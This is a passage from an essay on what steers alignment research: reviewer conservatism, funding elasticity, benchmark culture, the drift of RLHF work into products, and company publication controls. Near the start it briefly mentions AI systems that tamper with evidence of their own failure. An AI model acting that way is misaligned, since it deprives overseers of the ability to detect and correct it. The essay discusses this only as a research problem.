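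Alignment has some of these protections. Many of its researchers say they joined because of a particular danger, and its largest donor shares their concern. But alignment researchers can't see failure the way conservationists can. Wentworth's hard problem concerns systems that tamper with the evidence, so the field could neglect it for years without any count of losses to reveal the neglect.

### How much six cases can prove

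Critics made four of these cases famous by complaining about them, so the cases are poor evidence of how often redirection happens. If only ten of 100 young fields lost their central problem after gaining money and posts, an author looking for examples would still have ten to choose from. Fields whose members are content with their problems are harder to find because those members publish fewer complaints.

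Several of these accounts come from people who took part in the disputes they describe. Drexler had lost control of the word "nanotechnology", and Ackoff had lost an argument within operations research. Evans and Frickel were outsiders with better evidence, but both chose their cases because something interesting had changed. Only Denizel and colleagues sampled a field's articles without choosing them to fit a story, and the history they found differs from the one the field's critics had told.

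The cases are better evidence about how redirection can happen. Operations research shifted over about ten years. Part of bioethics narrowed because its official audience changed, while academics elsewhere continued the older debate. Cancer funding and a testing law drew genetic toxicologists away from inherited damage, and university departments played no part. Of the four cases, only operations research gives much support to the fear that universities in particular would redirect alignment, and even there researchers outside universities also wrote theory.

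To estimate fairly how often fields change their problems, researchers would need to choose the fields without knowing which had changed, for example by taking every field that gained its first journal in a given decade. Some researchers, who didn't know the outcome, would record each field's early problems, and others would classify a random sample of its later articles. Alignment would be easier to study this way than most fields, because its members have already published several lists of what they consider the hard problems. In ten years, someone could check how many papers still addressed the problems on those lists.

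## What steers research: reviewers, funders or companies

The history of older fields suggests that universities are at most one of several causes when research changes direction. Reviewers, funders and employers also decide which work to reward.

### Safe papers and risky ones

The earlier example of students choosing between a tractable problem and a hard one used invented figures. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in a sociology journal in 2015) measured a real choice of this kind in biomedical chemistry. The study analyzed about 6.5 million abstracts from 1934 to 2008 and counted two chemicals as linked if the same paper mentioned both. A paper could repeat a known link, link two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a new chemical. Repeating a known link is the safe choice because it will probably produce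 a publishable result.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links repeated known ones, 12.4 percent joined known chemicals in a new way, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although untried pairings outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

Riskier papers earned more citations on average. The table's last column shows how often a riskier project would have to succeed, relative to a safe one, to earn as many citations overall.

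| Newest thing in the paper | Mean citations, 1983–2002 | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (only known links) | 8.38 | 100% |
| A new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| A new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed this often, so a researcher who cared only about citations should play safe. In the invented example, attempts at the hard problem succeeded one-twelfth as often as attempts at the tractable one. At those odds, a risky paper would need 12 times as many citations as a safe one to justify the risk, but the largest premium in the table is 54 percent.

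Some researchers take the risk anyway, probably hoping for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had made new links more often than other authors.

Failed projects leave no papers, so Foster and colleagues had to guess how often risky ones fail. The study also combined all authors, so it cannot show whether company scientists were bolder than professors. James Evans, one of the three researchers, blamed incentives. He suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people instead of projects so that they could mix safe and risky work, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Bell Labs belonged to a telephone company with a near-monopoly. Its example shows that a company can support risky research when competitors aren't pressing it, but AI companies don't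 have that protection.

Another scientist told Inside Science that very little truly innovative research survives review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But he thought steady progress could sometimes matter more than disruptive ideas.

But reviewers can't be the whole explanation for caution. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues used 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. Large moves were also harder to publish and less likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5 percent, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). Patents showed a similar pattern, and since no journal reviewer or tenure committee approves patents, part of the drop in impact probably reflects lost expertise.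 An anonymous evaluator, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of moving and to other explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer.

If the penalty is real, it is a reason to train PhDs in alignment itself, since they would have no old specialty to leave. But students who did their PhDs on the easier alignment problems would face the same penalty if they later turned to the hard ones.

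### The price of a new topic

Funders can try to outweigh these incentives with money, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much this takes. The NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children, and invites proposals.

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), a summary for a general audience, the economist Kyle Myers explains how to test whether NIH grants for research on a chosen topic had any effect. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the NIH's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

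Myers estimated the price of changing topic from the money on offer in each competition, the similarity between each scientist's earlier papers and the topic, and whether the scientist applied. The more money it takes to draw scientists into a competition on an unfamiliar topic, the more the change costs them. By this method, a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change topic by 30 percent, which is a common change in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. Myers adds in the published paper that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

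The Alignment Project's grants averaged roughly $600,000. If Myers's estimate applied to alignment, grants of this size would mainly attract people whose work was already close to it. Drawing researchers into alignment probably takes less money than the estimate implies, because a biologist may have a laboratory and staff devoted to one topic, while a theorist mostly needs time. Students should need even less, because they have little earlier work to abandon.

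The fading effect is a bigger worry. Many of the Alignment Project's winners could return to their old topics in about five years unless someone keeps paying them, usually through permanent posts. Myers also points out that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories. Donors who want more people on the hard problems could pay scientists while they learn the new field.

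### Judging research by test scores

Alignment researchers who join computer science departments also face machine learning's own way of judging work, the benchmark. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset with separate parts for training and testing, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a famous early benchmark, tests how well programs recognize handwritten digits. A reviewer can use the scores to compare two methods without understanding either well.

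According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the American defense research agency DARPA used its authority and money to make shared tests the norm in AI research. This helped move the field from symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, toward machine learning.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw on interviews and computational analysis to argue that AI research has become a monoculture that concentrates on building ever-larger deep learning models. When a prestigious publication requires a record score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods." *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that quotes this passage, also reports their view that benchmarks helped to push out several older methods after about 2014. Deep learning reliably scores higher with more computing power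 and data, and the older methods benefited less from the tests. Universities took part, but a government agency had set the standard, which came to favor work for which companies have the most resources.

The focus on benchmarks has also achieved a lot. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone, and the field advanced anyway. But *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that the field still judges work by leaderboard gains, even though the winner often depends on which test set researchers choose, and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

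AI safety has benchmarks too, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether they measure anything separate from general ability. They gave dozens of open language models a capability score each, based on the single factor behind the models' results on ordinary tests of ability. They then compared these scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark. In *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, they report that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on many of these tests just by training a more capable model.

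A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models give true answers more often, a good test of truthfulness should show it. But a researcher who raises a model's score on such a test may have achieved only what ordinary progress in AI would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist as models grow. Their results concern models from 2024 or earlier, so the share of highly correlated tests could be different now. The *Alignment Journal* avoids this problem by rejecting benchmark papers.

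### How human feedback became a product

AI companies have no tenure committees, but Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What Just Happened?* that alignment work at the companies drifted toward making models more capable.

Around 2018, researchers had several proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Geoffrey Irving was developing one called debate. Another, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, would combine many systems that safely imitate people into a more capable one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was meant to be a first step toward such methods.

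According to Ngo, the companies never really went beyond the first step. At OpenAI, the work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. In 2021 some alignment researchers joined WebGPT, a project to let models browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web."

DeepMind followed a similar path after Irving moved there from OpenAI. Irving helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. The Sparrow paper presented the work as alignment research, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said a real chatbot needed the method. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo replies that such assistants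 barely existed, so Anthropic was inventing the product it proposed to align.

Ngo thinks the researchers' reasoning made this drift easy. Many wanted to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but nobody can observe how fast each would have advanced without them. A researcher could usually imagine a future in which an attractive project did more good than harm. Some argued, for example, that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements, making later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend faster progress on nearly every input to AI, which left little to slow AI progress later.

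Ngo's chronology relies largely on published papers and books, but the claims about motives are harder to check. Ngo admits joining OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, but that doesn't show why anyone else joined. Ngo also withdrew one criticism of Dario Amodei after seeing further evidence.

Christiano had already defended work on RLHF in Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. Debate and similar proposals also use the same technical ingredients as RLHF. He thought that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that simpler training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well commercially. He said each project to improve RLHF needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure,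 and didn't automatically count as alignment research.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the commercial point in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and was much easier for the public to use. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its release in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess.

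The dispute over weeks is about whether the work did harm. Whether it was a case of redirection depends on why researchers didn't get further with the harder step. On Christiano's account, they needed better models. He had expected debate to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100 in the size of model required. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, argues in a comment on Ngo's essay that researchers need to understand a simple method first, because otherwise they can't tell whether debate adds anything to it.

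Both reasons are plausible, but Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory, and Irving eventually left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute and then Resolution. So two of the people who had proposed the harder step pursued it outside the companies that profited from the easier one. This suggests that the employers' priorities were part of the cause, though Marks's team is an example of a company funding some of this work.

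### Research that companies hold back

Companies also influence which results other researchers see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that researchers there avoid projects they expect company reviewers to block. If so, a count of blocked papers would understate the effect of review.

Commercial pressure on researchers seems to have grown as AI companies' business has grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial demands but thought that this would be harder now. Transformer reports that the tighter controls at OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022.

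DeepMind was already cautious about what its staff said in public, according to a commenter on Ngo's essay who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018. The commenter recalls that the team refused or edited material that might cause controversy, and that researchers asked about extinction were told to call such fears science-fiction alarmism. The commenter blames middle managers, not the company's leaders, and says that it took months of internal argument to relax the rule and that the situation has steadily improved since.

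Marks publishes less than before, and concern about appearances has little to do with it. Some of the unpublished work applies familiar techniques to Anthropic's own systems, and some would reveal how the company trains its models. Some would also make competitors' models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Published papers are therefore a poor guide to what alignment researchers at AI companies do.

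Independent groups can avoid these controls, but they have to satisfy funders. Jan Kulveit of ACS, a research group in Prague, commented that in early 2023 its members discussed several ways to get more out of language models. They didn't publish these ideas, because the ideas would have made AI more capable, and carried on with theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit complains that people get almost no credit for what they decide not to do. A university would not solve that problem, since a hiring committee can't assess a paper that a candidate chose not to write.

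### A remedy or a second source of pressure

Training AI models on human feedback became a commercial method without help from tenure committees. Whether an academic discipline would improve alignment research depends on how much the people who evaluate its research would favor different work from what companies want.

Universities and companies might want different things from research. A university doesn't need to sell a model, so a theorem with no commercial use can help its author win tenure. Academic careers would bias research toward work that reviewers can easily check, but a field with two different biases should neglect fewer problems than a field with one.

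Academics and companies could also reward much the same work. If the first professors of alignment came from machine learning, they might judge work by benchmark scores that rise with general capability, and many of their students would want jobs at AI companies. Professors and company researchers would then benefit from the same kinds of papers, and a discipline would add to the existing pressure to write them.

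Comparing papers by employer could help tell these possibilities apart. Raters who didn't know where the authors worked would judge whether each paper addressed one of the published lists of hard problems. A discipline would look more like a remedy if university papers did so more often than company papers, and more like a second source of pressure if they neglected the same problems. Nonprofits would be a useful third group because they have no tenure committees or customers. If their papers also neglected the hard problems, the more likely causes would be the donors or the difficulty of the problems. Companies don't publish all their research, so the raters would also need internal project lists, or at least interviews with former staff.

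Researchers could also follow people who change employers, although many of them move because they have already decided to change topic. The Alignment Project offers a better comparison because it funded only some of the applicants it shortlisted. Someone could repeat Myers's method by taking winners and losers with similar scores and checking what each was working on five years later. Differences between those who had found permanent university posts and those who had not would be suggestive, though the posts would not be assigned at random.

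Experiments by funders would provide the strongest evidence. IFP, an American think tank, says there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about solutions, and recommends dedicated units inside the government's science agencies to test new ways of funding research. An alignment donor could run such a test sooner by randomly assigning equally promising researchers to either five years of support with no publication targets or ordinary project grants.
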